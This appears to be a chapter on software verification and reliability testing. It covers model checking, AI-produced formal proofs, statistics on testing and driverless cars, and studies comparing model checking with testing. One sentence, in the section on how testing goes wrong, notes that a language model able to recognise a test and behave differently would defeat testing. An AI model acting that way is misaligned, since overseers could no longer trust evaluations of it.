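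4. If there is no counterexample, the tool tests the system on further inputs and compares the outputs with the model's predictions. A wrong prediction leads to a better model and back to step 2. If all the predictions hold, the tool stops.

Even an inaccurate model can suggest a useful test. Suppose a server is supposed to lock an account after three wrong passwords in a row. The tool tries one wrong password and then the right one, and gets in, so it builds a first model in which wrong passwords have no effect. The model checker reports that three wrong passwords followed by the right one would open the account, and the tool tries that sequence on the server. If the account opens, the tool has found a bug; otherwise, the refusal shows that the server counts wrong passwords and the model is wrong.

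*Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on systems simulated from 77 state machines. Earlier researchers had learned these state machines from real software, including Bluetooth devices, servers for secure connections and industrial controllers. The simulated systems had 310 known violations of their specifications. The tool found 304 of them in at least one of 50 repetitions, and an average of 278 per repetition.

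Most users of learned models run the model checker only once, when the model seems complete. The study compared this approach with checking every intermediate model, using 118 violations in systems small enough to learn completely. Waiting for the full model took 251,733 queries on average, while checking the intermediate models took 4,047. One controller had 3,966 states, but models averaging 14 states were enough to expose violations of five of its 17 properties.

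There is no such shortcut to showing that a property holds. For systems that satisfied at least one of their properties, checking every intermediate model took on average 92% of the queries needed to learn the full model, because the tool has to keep searching until it reaches its stopping point. Even then, it hasn't proved anything about an unknown system. Pellen and colleagues could stop when the learned model was correct because they already had the correct model to compare it with. Someone testing a real black box can't rule out another state that only a long sequence of inputs would reach, unless they can assume a limit on the number of states.

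The study also compared black-box checking with generating tests directly from the specification. The second method got ten times as many tests but found only 32 of the 48 violations, while black-box checking found all 48. The researchers had picked violations that black-box checking could find with moderate effort, so its speed is better evidence than its perfect score. For the 32 violations that both methods found, black-box checking needed about 1,200 inputs on average and the other method about 127,000.

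Real systems are much slower than simulated ones. Learning a model of one real SSH server, which handles remote logins, took two days, but 40 seconds in simulation. Pellen and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments on real implementations would take decades.

### Proving facts about compiled code

AI has made it practical to work without a hand-written model of the program, even for proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and Theorem, a firm that specialises in such proofs, started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed arbitrary data to a library to see whether it crashes, and turned them into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs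 for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never have covered them all.

Reports differ on the length of the proofs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) give 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) refers to a billion. OpenNET also mentions about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. If that is typical and each of the 239 entry points has its own program, the total is about 143 million, so 180 million is much more plausible than a billion. The length matters little for assurance because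 a computer checks every line, but people have to examine the proofs' assumptions.

A proof about source code assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly and that the engineers have the right semantics for a language such as C, which has many special cases. A proof about the binary, the file of machine instructions that the compiler produces, needs neither assumption, and it covers the standard library if that is part of the file. But it still relies on the program that checks the proof and on a model of how the processor executes each instruction and how the operating system handles requests, and it covers only the functions that the fuzz test calls.

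Anthropic and Theorem proved their results about libraries compiled into RISC-V binaries with musl, a small standard library. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quoting Anthropic's account, that most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different standard library, glibc. So the proofs are about binaries that few people use.

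Although the guarantee doesn't carry over to most users' machines, the bug discoveries do, because an error in the source code usually affects every version compiled from it. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

Leip's team, from the security firms Zellic and V12, is trying to prove similar things about x86 binaries with glibc. This is harder because glibc picks highly optimised code to suit the processor. Its routine for comparing text has 45 jumps in 316 instructions, while musl's routine on RISC-V has four jumps in 14 instructions. The team has proved a security property for every run of one such program. The proof assumes a specific processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside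 the program.

Not crashing is also a modest requirement, since a decompression program that always returned an empty file would meet it. Claude therefore proved a stronger property of the zlib code in the Linux kernel, that it follows the published standard for the format. Cryptography engineers need this kind of result more than most engineers do, because, as Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains, the code that companies ship rarely looks like the clean algorithm in the standard.

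In probably the most ambitious example so far, Google DeepMind's agents proved several security properties of the unmodified machine code of the messaging app Signal (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, November 2026). One is forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. Those 26,000 lines would fill roughly 500 printed pages, which a team of experts can read, but only slowly.

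### Where verified software fails

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found by review and testing, in three systems whose developers had proved them correct. Some of the bugs could crash a server or return wrong results. Most were in the code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, where the proofs relied on false assumptions. The rest were in the specifications and the verification tools, and none was in the verified protocols.

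Compilers show the same pattern. Csmith, which generates random C programs, found no bugs in the CompCert compiler's verified optimisation steps but did find some in its unverified front end. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* cites this finding to explain the results of the 2026 fuzzing of the compression library that agents had written and verified in Lean. The experimenter had removed all the theorems and documentation beforehand, because the fuzzing agent might give up if it learned that the code was supposed to have no bugs.

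The bug it found in Lean's runtime is a matter of simple arithmetic. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory, but it calculates with 64-bit numbers, which go back to zero after 2^64 − 1. If a file claims to contain 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum is

24 + 2^64 − 1 = 2^64 + 23,

which the computer stores as 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then allows a read of far more. Dijkstra's remainder program could fail for the same reason. Proofs about neural networks can have a related problem if they treat the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact.

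A proof about the compiled program would have had to account for this bug, because the compiled program includes the runtime. Where engineers can't remove an assumption this way, they can test it or add a monitor that checks it while the system is in use.

### Specifications that are wrong or empty

As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the risk moves into the specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise the company's agent software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but warn that it doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. If the AI also chooses what to prove, somebody still has to check that it chose the right thing.

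AI often chooses the wrong formal statement even in mathematics, where the intended statement is usually much clearer than in software. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, many with computer-checked proofs. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 checked files did not state the theorem that their paper claimed. The proof checker could not detect the mismatch because the paper was not part of its input.

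A small mistake in a specification can make a false claim provable. Suppose a student is told that 3^x = 5, as in an example from the benchmark FaithformBench, and has to work out 3^(x+2). The answer is 9 × 5 = 45, but the student gets 54 and writes in Lean that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 54. This should have no proof, but Lean will accept one if the student declares x to be a natural number. The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so no natural number satisfies the condition and the claim has no cases in which it could fail. Logicians call such a claim vacuously true. The student should have declared x to be a real number, so that x could be about 1.46.

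Simple checks can catch conditions that are impossible to satisfy. One is to ask for an example that satisfies them, which the student would fail to find. Another is to try to prove the opposite conclusion from the same conditions. If Lean accepts proofs both that 3^(x+2) is 54 and that it isn't, the conditions must be impossible.

Model checking has the same problem. The rule that a microwave never cooks with its door open holds in any model in which the door never opens. To rule this out, an engineer can give the tool a second property, "the door never opens", and expect it to fail with a counterexample in which the door opens. If the model is an over-approximation, that run may be spurious, so the engineer should repeat it on a real microwave.

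Some specifications rule out no programs even though their conditions can be met. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. If an engineer uses natural numbers for money, "the balance is never negative" is true of every program, including one that lets customers spend without limit. A good way to catch this is to break the program on purpose and rerun the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak. This method also catches the sorting specification that five zeros can satisfy.

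Leip's theorem about the x86 program also needs this kind of check. It states that every run that reaches the main part of the program ends in a specified way, but it allows a run to crash or get stuck while glibc is starting up. If every run got stuck there, the theorem would still be true but almost worthless. Running the program once and seeing it get past startup is enough to rule that out, without further proof.

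## Testing the full system and calculating what the results show

A single run can show that a specification isn't empty, but it takes many runs to show that a system rarely fails. The number of runs depends on how rare the failures must be.

### How many tests without a failure

Suppose that each test fails with probability p and that the tests are independent. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs n to be so large that a system with failure rate p would pass all n tests only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

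n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Showing that the corridor robot's wheel slips less than once in a million steps therefore takes about three million steps without a slip. If one slip occurs, the tester needs about 4.7 million steps to support the same claim, and with two slips about 6.3 million.

The 95% is the probability that the test catches a system exactly at the limit, not the probability that the system is good enough. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) preferred to ask how long the system will keep working. They calculated that, for an observer with no earlier opinion about the system, the chance of another t hours without failure after T hours without failure is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a one in two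 chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000.

For both calculations, the tests have to be independent and drawn from the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the situations the system meets in use. We learn little more from a thousand drives down the same empty street than from one, and a program that leaks memory and crashes after 100 hours will pass any number of one-hour tests. The system also has to stay the same throughout testing, since a change to the software may introduce new faults.

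Finally, somebody or something has to recognise a failure. Sifakis calls this part of the test equipment the oracle. If the oracle notices only half of the failures, 3/p clean tests show only that the failure rate is below 2p. Even a good oracle can be slow. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that checking an answer often takes much longer than computing it.

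### Failure rates too low to measure

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected over the combined lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Rushby (1993), in *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, explains how this requirement translates into a maximum failure rate. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10^7 hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, each of these 100 possible failures may occur at most about once in 10^9 hours.

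By the 3/p rule, demonstrating this takes 3 × 10^9 hours without failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli used a requirement ten times as strict, a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a system just meeting it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. They then examined three ways to shorten the tests.

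One approach is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about another 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that average in testing, and reaching an average of 1,054 took 70 times the new average. Returns diminish because frequent bugs show up early and the remaining ones are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and only more testing would reveal it.

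Another way is to run the tests faster than real time, which works for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years of testing would take 16 months. But flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so the same approach would save no time. Computing power is much cheaper than in 1993, and a million processors could run 3 × 10^9 hours of tests in about four months. Getting the inputs is now the harder problem, because nobody has recordings of three billion hours of flight, and simulated inputs are only as good as the simulator.

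The last way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in 10^12 runs. Testers could then measure each version's failure rate separately and calculate the rate of joint failures. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. More testing can't easily rule out joint failures. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test will most likely show no joint failure.

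Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers built a system this reliable, they wouldn't know it until the system had been used for a very long time. Rushby reports that the aviation guidelines therefore assign no failure rates to software. This reflects the limits of testing, but it means nobody demonstrates that the software meets the required rate. It is probably better to design the rest of the system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. Britain's guidelines for nuclear plants told engineers to assume that safety software fails at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems, and to add separate safety mechanisms. Engineers can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with only about 30,000 tests, provided the software passes them all.

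### What driverless miles show

Driverless cars don't need as low a failure rate as aircraft, because they are judged against human drivers, who set a much lower standard. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research institute RAND, calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The relative error of a count is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so measuring the death rate to within 20% would require (1.96/0.2)^2 ≈ 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without one would show with the same confidence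 that the cars' injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles on their own, almost always with a person ready to take over. By the end of June 2026, their successors at Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the 275 million in the RAND calculation. This doesn't settle the question of deaths, because the calculation requires those miles to be free of deaths, and Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. After a single death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

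The evidence on injuries is now strong. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. A count that small could be luck, but even at the usual 95% upper limit for a count of three, which is 8.8, the reduction would be about 85%.

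This assumes that the human benchmark is right, and that benchmark is easy to get wrong. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. Comparing its figures with human crashes per mile would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. Human drivers also don't report about a third of injury crashes, and Waymo corrects for this in the figure for all injuries but not in the one for serious injuries.

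An independent check gave similar results. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), read the reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies, some with a person supervising. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% met this standard, even counting the doubtful cases, because companies had to report incidents as small as a scrape. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, though over few miles. Teoh and colleagues consider their method too laborious to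 keep using as fleets grow.

Average human drivers may also be too easy a benchmark. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, notes that new cars are much safer than the average car on the road, which is 12 years old. An analysis of insurance claims used a harder benchmark, comparing 25.3 million Waymo miles with human driving in recent cars that have driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the result as 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo.

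So the data support the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on ordinary streets in the cities it has served. They don't yet show how often the cars kill people, how they perform in snow or on freeways, or how safe other companies' cars are, since those companies don't publish their mileage. The cars also drive only on city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

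Waymo's total also mixes miles driven by many versions of its software. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), defends RAND's arithmetic but stresses that it assumes the same system used in the same way. The 81% over 50 million miles and the 82% over 271 million are close, so updates do not seem to have made the cars much worse on average, but neither figure shows how safe the next update will be. Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before these data exist, using a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence.

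### Looking for failures instead of waiting for them

Most miles are uneventful, so testers can find more bugs by choosing their tests. They can use a coverage criterion to see what they have not tried yet. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line of the program, and branch coverage requires every decision to go both ways. For the sorting program that uses quicksort only on long lists, either criterion would have shown that tests with four records never reach the quicksort code.

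A stricter criterion, which aviation guidelines require for the most critical software, is that tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a microwave starts if somebody presses the button and the door is closed. Two tests can produce both outcomes without pressing the button with the door open. Meeting the stricter criterion takes three tests, including one that presses the button with the door open.

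Coverage doesn't reveal code that the programmer forgot to write, and full coverage doesn't imply any particular failure rate. It is also a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. A typical network runs the same lines for every image, so a handful of images may cover all of them.

Falsification is a more direct search for failures. The tester turns the specification into a score that shows how close a run came to violating it, and an optimisation program looks for the lowest score. Suppose a simulated car travels at 10 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It travels 5 metres before braking and another 10 before stopping. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, the car stops with 25 metres to spare; at 30 metres, it has 15 to spare. Because the score falls as the distance shrinks, the program keeps reducing the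 distance and finds a collision within a few runs. Choosing the distance at random between 0 and 1,000 metres would take about 67 runs on average to find one.

The search works less well if the score is misleading. In the original corridor, where the robot always moves two cells, distance from the shaft seems a natural score. The search would steer the robot to cell 500, one cell from the shaft, and keep trying small variations there, even though the robot can never fall in. The search can also miss a failure that is far from the cases with bad scores, which is likely in software whose behaviour changes abruptly.

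Falsification doesn't estimate how often failures occur. If 100 of 1,000 runs chosen by the optimiser end in a collision, the failure rate in use may still be one in a billion, because the optimiser searches for failures. If no run ends in a collision, the 3/p rule still doesn't apply, because the runs don't come from the operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about stress testing, which they see as a way to debug a system rather than measure its reliability.

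### Importance sampling

Testers can concentrate on dangerous situations and still estimate the failure rate if they know how much more often they tested each situation than it occurs. Let f(x) be the probability of situation x in use and q(x) its probability in the tests. After n tests of situations x1, …, xn, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ fail(xi) × f(xi)/q(xi),

where fail(xi) is 1 if test i failed and 0 if it passed. A situation that is 5,000 times as common in the tests as in use gets a weight of 1/5,000, which cancels the distortion. On average the estimate is exactly right, provided that the tests can include every situation in which the system may fail.

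Suppose a car meets ice on one trip in 10,000, crashes on 1% of icy trips and never crashes otherwise. Its true crash rate is one in a million trips. A tester who doesn't know this runs 10,000 trips in a simulator and puts ice on half of them. About 50 of the 5,000 icy trips end in a crash, and each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is

50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000001,

which is correct, with a typical error of about 14%. Seeing 50 crashes by plain sampling would have taken 50 million trips.

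The method works this well only if the tester knows which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes in every dust storm, and storms occur on one ice-free trip in 100,000. The true crash rate is then about 11 in a million. But the 5,000 trips without ice have only about a 5% chance of including a storm, so the tester will usually still report one in a million, with the same small margin of error. If a storm does occur, that crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 200 in a million. A few failures with very large weights are therefore a warning that the tests concentrate on the wrong situations. The tester should also run a falsification search first and use the failures it finds to help decide where to put the extra tests.

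The weights also depend on f. If ice occurs on one trip in 1,000 rather than the assumed one in 10,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and running more simulated trips will not reveal the error.

### Sampling a model

Statistical model checking applies random testing to an abstract model. The engineer gives every uncertain event in the model a probability, and the tool generates random runs, checks each against the specification and counts violations. About 18,400 runs are enough to estimate the probability of a violation to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many states the model has, so the method is attractive for models too large to search exhaustively. Runs can also be very fast. At a millisecond each, three billion take 35 days on one processor.

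Inside the model, most of the assumptions behind the 3/p rule hold automatically. The runs are independent, the model doesn't change, and the tool can read every variable that the specification mentions. The profile is also right, but only because the engineer invented it.

The method therefore has the weaknesses of both approaches. Random runs of the corridor model may never include the one-in-a-million slip that an exhaustive search finds. And if the real wheel slips ten times as often as the engineer assumed, the estimated risk will be about ten times too low. The engineer also has to assign a probability to the robot's choice between forward and back, which an exhaustive search can leave open. This probability affects the estimate, because a robot that is equally likely to go either way at each step will reach the shaft much less often than one heading for the far end of the corridor.

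### How testing goes wrong

Correct arithmetic can still give a wrong answer if the profile is out of date. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon start driving without a human in Denver, where it snows, while the cities in its crash statistics have little snow. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a car has one serious crash per ten million miles on dry roads and one per million in snow. If it drives a fifth of its miles in snow, its overall rate is

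0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28

per million miles, nearly three times the rate on dry roads, although the software is the same. A language model that can recognise a test and behave differently breaks the same assumption in a worse way, since its behaviour in use may not appear in the tests at all.

A simulator that differs from reality limits what any number of runs can show. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to calculate with a doubtful assumption, which is to suppose that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. Applied to a simulator, this gives

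real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + probability of a situation that the simulator gets wrong.

If the simulator is wrong about one trip in 10,000, perhaps because it leaves out glare from a low sun, reducing the first term from 10^-6 to 10^-9 achieves almost nothing. The money would be better spent on comparing the simulator with real drives. Seshia's track experiment, in which 6.5% of simulations were wrongly reassuring, suggests that the second term can be large.

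Testers can also fool themselves by repeating a test until the system passes. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 and the test is 3,000 runs without failure. A system exactly at the limit passes only 5% of the time. But if the team makes a small change after every failed attempt and starts again, and the changes do nothing, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

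Real fixes usually help, so the problem is rarely this bad. It is worse if the team reuses the same 3,000 runs, because engineers can then fix exactly those cases and leave similar ones broken. The team can avoid this by doing new runs after every change, and it should publish the number of failed attempts along with the final pass.

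## Experiments that applied both approaches to the same software

Rushby claims that exploring all of a simplified model finds more bugs than running some of the real system. Only a few researchers have checked this by applying both approaches to the same software. Their results conflict, partly because they looked for different kinds of bugs and partly because the best tools now mix the two approaches.

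### NASA's Mars rover

In *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software* (2004), Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues had four teams of two look for bugs in the executive of K9, an experimental rover. The executive is the program that carries out plans. A plan might require the first drive to end within 20 seconds and the second to start at most ten seconds later. The executive has several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. For example, one keeps track of time and another sends commands to the rover. The researchers translated the core of the program from C++ into 7,300 lines of Java to suit the tools.

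They then put back old bugs that the developers had fixed. They counted ten of these: four deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever; one data race, in which two threads use the same variable at once and at least one changes it; and five errors in carrying out plans. Each team spent 16 hours on each of three versions of the program, for a total of nearly 400 hours across all teams.

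One team tested the program in the usual way, writing awkward plans, running them on two operating systems and changing thread priorities to try to provoke a deadlock. Another team used Java PathFinder, a model checker that runs the Java code itself and tries the different orders in which the threads could take their steps. A third used runtime analysis, which checks a single run for signs of errors that could have occurred if the threads had run in a different order. For example, if one thread takes lock A and then lock B, while another takes B and then A, each can end up holding one lock and waiting for the other. The tool reports this danger even if the run didn't deadlock. The last team used static analysis, which examines source code without running it. Its results aren't comparable because the team worked on a C version and looked for other kinds of bugs.

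The testers missed at least five of the ten bugs: two deadlocks, the race and two plan errors. The model-checking team found almost all ten, including the race and both of those deadlocks, one of which nobody else found. The runtime team did best on the plan errors and found the race in every version. The plan errors that the testers missed came from malformed plans. The testers had set out to try such plans but didn't go through the combinations systematically.

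The developers had already found all these bugs once, probably by ordinary methods, so the choice of bugs should if anything have favoured testing. But the teams also reported 18 bugs that the researchers hadn't known about, although some may be duplicates. Model checking found only two of them, both of which other teams also found. Testing and runtime analysis found many more, with little overlap. Brat and colleagues left all 18 out of the comparison because they couldn't tell which were distinct, which is defensible but removes the results on which model checking did worst.

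Each team had two people, so one talented debugger could also have changed the outcome. Both members of the model-checking team were doctoral students in the subject. One of them had worked on the tool, which some of the researchers had helped create. The researchers say their results don't generalise.

### Why the model-checking team replaced the clock

The executive constantly compares times, and a model checker can't try every possible moment. The researchers therefore supplied a version in which any query about time could return any answer. This over-approximation also allows impossible results, such as one query indicating that 20 seconds have passed and a later one indicating that they haven't.

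The team got a counterexample almost at once, then spent hours working out that it was spurious, which required understanding a complicated program that was new to them. To avoid spending the rest of the experiment this way, they wrote a new clock. It starts at zero and, whenever the program reads it, either stays where it is or jumps forward by a random amount, until it reaches a maximum and stops.

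A clock that never runs backwards causes fewer false alarms, but this one stops at a maximum value, so the model leaves out everything that happens later. If the clock stops at 30 seconds, a bug in the handling of a 40-second deadline can't appear in the model. By using this clock, the team gave up any chance of a proof and risked missing real bugs.

It was still a good decision for finding bugs, and Brat and colleagues agree. The new clock allowed all the seeded plan errors that model checking could find. But the first counterexample had pointed to a real bug: its particular run was impossible, but the same error could also occur in a possible one. The researchers, who knew the code well, could find every known bug with the original clock. So the amount of work an over-approximation creates depends a lot on who interprets the counterexamples, and an AI agent that reads code quickly could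 probably reduce it.

The researchers' own mistakes also hid bugs. They supplied a generator that was supposed to produce every plan up to a certain size, but it left some out, so the team missed a plan error until the last version. After the experiment, the researchers combined the methods. A model checker generated the plans and the rules each should satisfy, and a monitor checked the program against those rules as it ran the plans.

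### Thousands of C programs

Comparing automatic tools removes the effect of individual skill and allows much larger numbers. Beyer and Lemberger (2017), in *Software Verification*, ran six test generators and four model checkers on 5,693 C programs, of which 1,490 contained a known bug. Each tool had 15 minutes of computing time per program. The bug always took the same form, a call to an error function that the program should never make. These are the results for the model checkers and three of the test generators:

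| Tool | Kind | Bugs found in all 1,490 programs | Bugs found in the 1,115 that compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC-incr | model checker | 949 | 830 |
| CPA-Seq | model checker | 889 | 819 |
| ESBMC-kInd | model checker | 844 | 761 |
| CBMC | model checker | 830 | 779 |
| Klee | test generator | 826 | 826 |
| AFL-fuzz | test generator | 605 | 605 |
| PRtest | test generator | 292 | 292 |

All four model checkers found more bugs than the best test generator, and the best model checker found 15% more. But nearly all of that difference comes from programs that can't be compiled and run. Most of these were Linux drivers missing parts of the surrounding code, so the test generators couldn't find bugs in them. Among the programs that compile, ESBMC-incr found only four more bugs than Klee, and Klee found more than the other three model checkers. Being able to analyse incomplete code is an advantage,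 but it doesn't show that model checkers are better at searching for bugs.

Klee is also an unusual tester, because it uses symbolic execution. It follows a path through the program with the inputs left as unknowns and uses a solver to find input values that would make the program take that path. AFL-fuzz, which runs the program on mutated inputs and keeps those that reach new code, found far fewer bugs than Klee, and the purely random PRtest found fewer still. The study therefore supports reasoning about code more strongly than it supports model checkers in particular. Even that evidence is biased, because the programs came from a competition for model checkers, whose developers could tune their tools to them. Two of the six test generators were built on model checkers, and those two did worst.

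The test generators made three of the 4,203 supposedly correct programs fail. These programs do fail when run as the benchmark prescribed, because of how the computer rounds decimals. Yet each of the four model checkers had declared at least one of the three correct.

*Six years later* (Beyer and Lemberger, 2025) reported the opposite overall result. It used data from two 2023 competitions, in which developers configured their own tools, to count the bugs found in 1,173 C programs. The test generators VeriFuzz and FuSeBMC found 964 and 939. The best of 31 model checkers, PeSCo, found 667.

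Both winners combine fuzzing with bounded model checking, which unrolls each loop a limited number of times and uses a solver to check whether any input leads to the error. Suppose a program goes wrong only if its first input is exactly 1,234,567 and a loop then runs 100,000 times. A fuzzer guessing at random would need about four billion tries on average to hit that 32-bit number, while a solver can derive it directly from the condition. But unrolling the loop 100,000 times produces an enormous formula, whereas running it takes a fraction of a second. A tool that gets the number from the solver and then runs the program avoids both problems.

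The labels "model checker" and "test generator" now mean little, since the same tool can compete as both. VeriFuzz also entered the competition for model checkers, where it found only 615 of the bugs. ESBMC-kInd found 660 bugs as a model checker and 352 as a test generator.

The size of the gap also depends on the choice of programs. VeriFuzz found 297 more bugs than PeSCo, and a single category, programs made from hardware designs, accounts for 210 of them. Without that category, VeriFuzz leads by 645 to 558 out of 679. The counting method, however, favors the model checkers, because a bug report counts if another analysis tool confirms it. Only 475 of PeSCo's 667 bugs also showed up when the program ran.

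The study measured only bug finding. Every program in it had a bug, so the tools had no chance to prove a program correct, which is the main purpose of some of the model checkers. VeriFuzz found no bug in 209 of the 1,173 programs (18%). The tools in the study date from before AI could write very long proofs. Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries turned up hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, so attempting a proof may now be a better way to find bugs than the 2023 results suggest.

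### Checking designs instead of code

The tools in both C studies analyse the program itself, whereas Rushby had simplified models in mind. In *Model-Based Quality Assurance of Automotive Software*, Jürjens, Reiß and Trachtenherz describe a small comparison closer to his claim. One of them built two models of the car-door software that controls the locks, windows and lights, and removed the errors that simulation revealed. Further testing then found five more errors in one model, and model checking found five in the other. The models were different and one person did everything, so the equal counts are weak evidence of how the methods compare. But the model checker easily found errors in timing and boundary conditions that were otherwise hard to detect.

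Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) report in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* that engineers used TLA+ on ten large systems and found it valuable in every case. One was DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Its designer had run it for long periods under heavy load, tested it with simulated network faults and written informal proofs that it was correct. He then spent a couple of weeks on a TLA+ model, and the model checker found a way for the system to lose data. The shortest sequence of events that causes the loss has 35 steps, and failures and recoveries have to coincide with other work in a particular order. Reviews and tests had missed the bug, and the designer was convinced that more of them wouldn't have helped.

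Another case allows a rough comparison of effort. A bug in a different algorithm had passed several reviews and surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer took two weeks to learn TLA+ and write a model, and the model checker then found the bug in seconds. The comparison isn't quite fair, because he knew there was a bug to find. But he also added the team's planned fix, which the team had already reviewed, to the model, and the checker found another run in which the problem still occurred.

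This is a report from practice with no control group, such as a second team that spent the same weeks on more testing, and there is no count of the design errors that the models missed. It also comes from people who were trying to persuade colleagues to use the method. They seem to have succeeded, since Amazon Web Services (2023) found more than 100 TLA+ models in its code repositories, and busy engineers would probably not have written so many if the models were useless.

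Newcombe and colleagues admit they don't know whether the code matches the models. They also describe a kind of failure their models can't predict. If a server slows down for a moment, its clients may give up waiting and send their requests again, which slows it further. No step violates the design, but customers can't use the service. The engineers knew of no feasible way to model this, so they relied on other techniques.

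### Concurrent, sequential and learned systems

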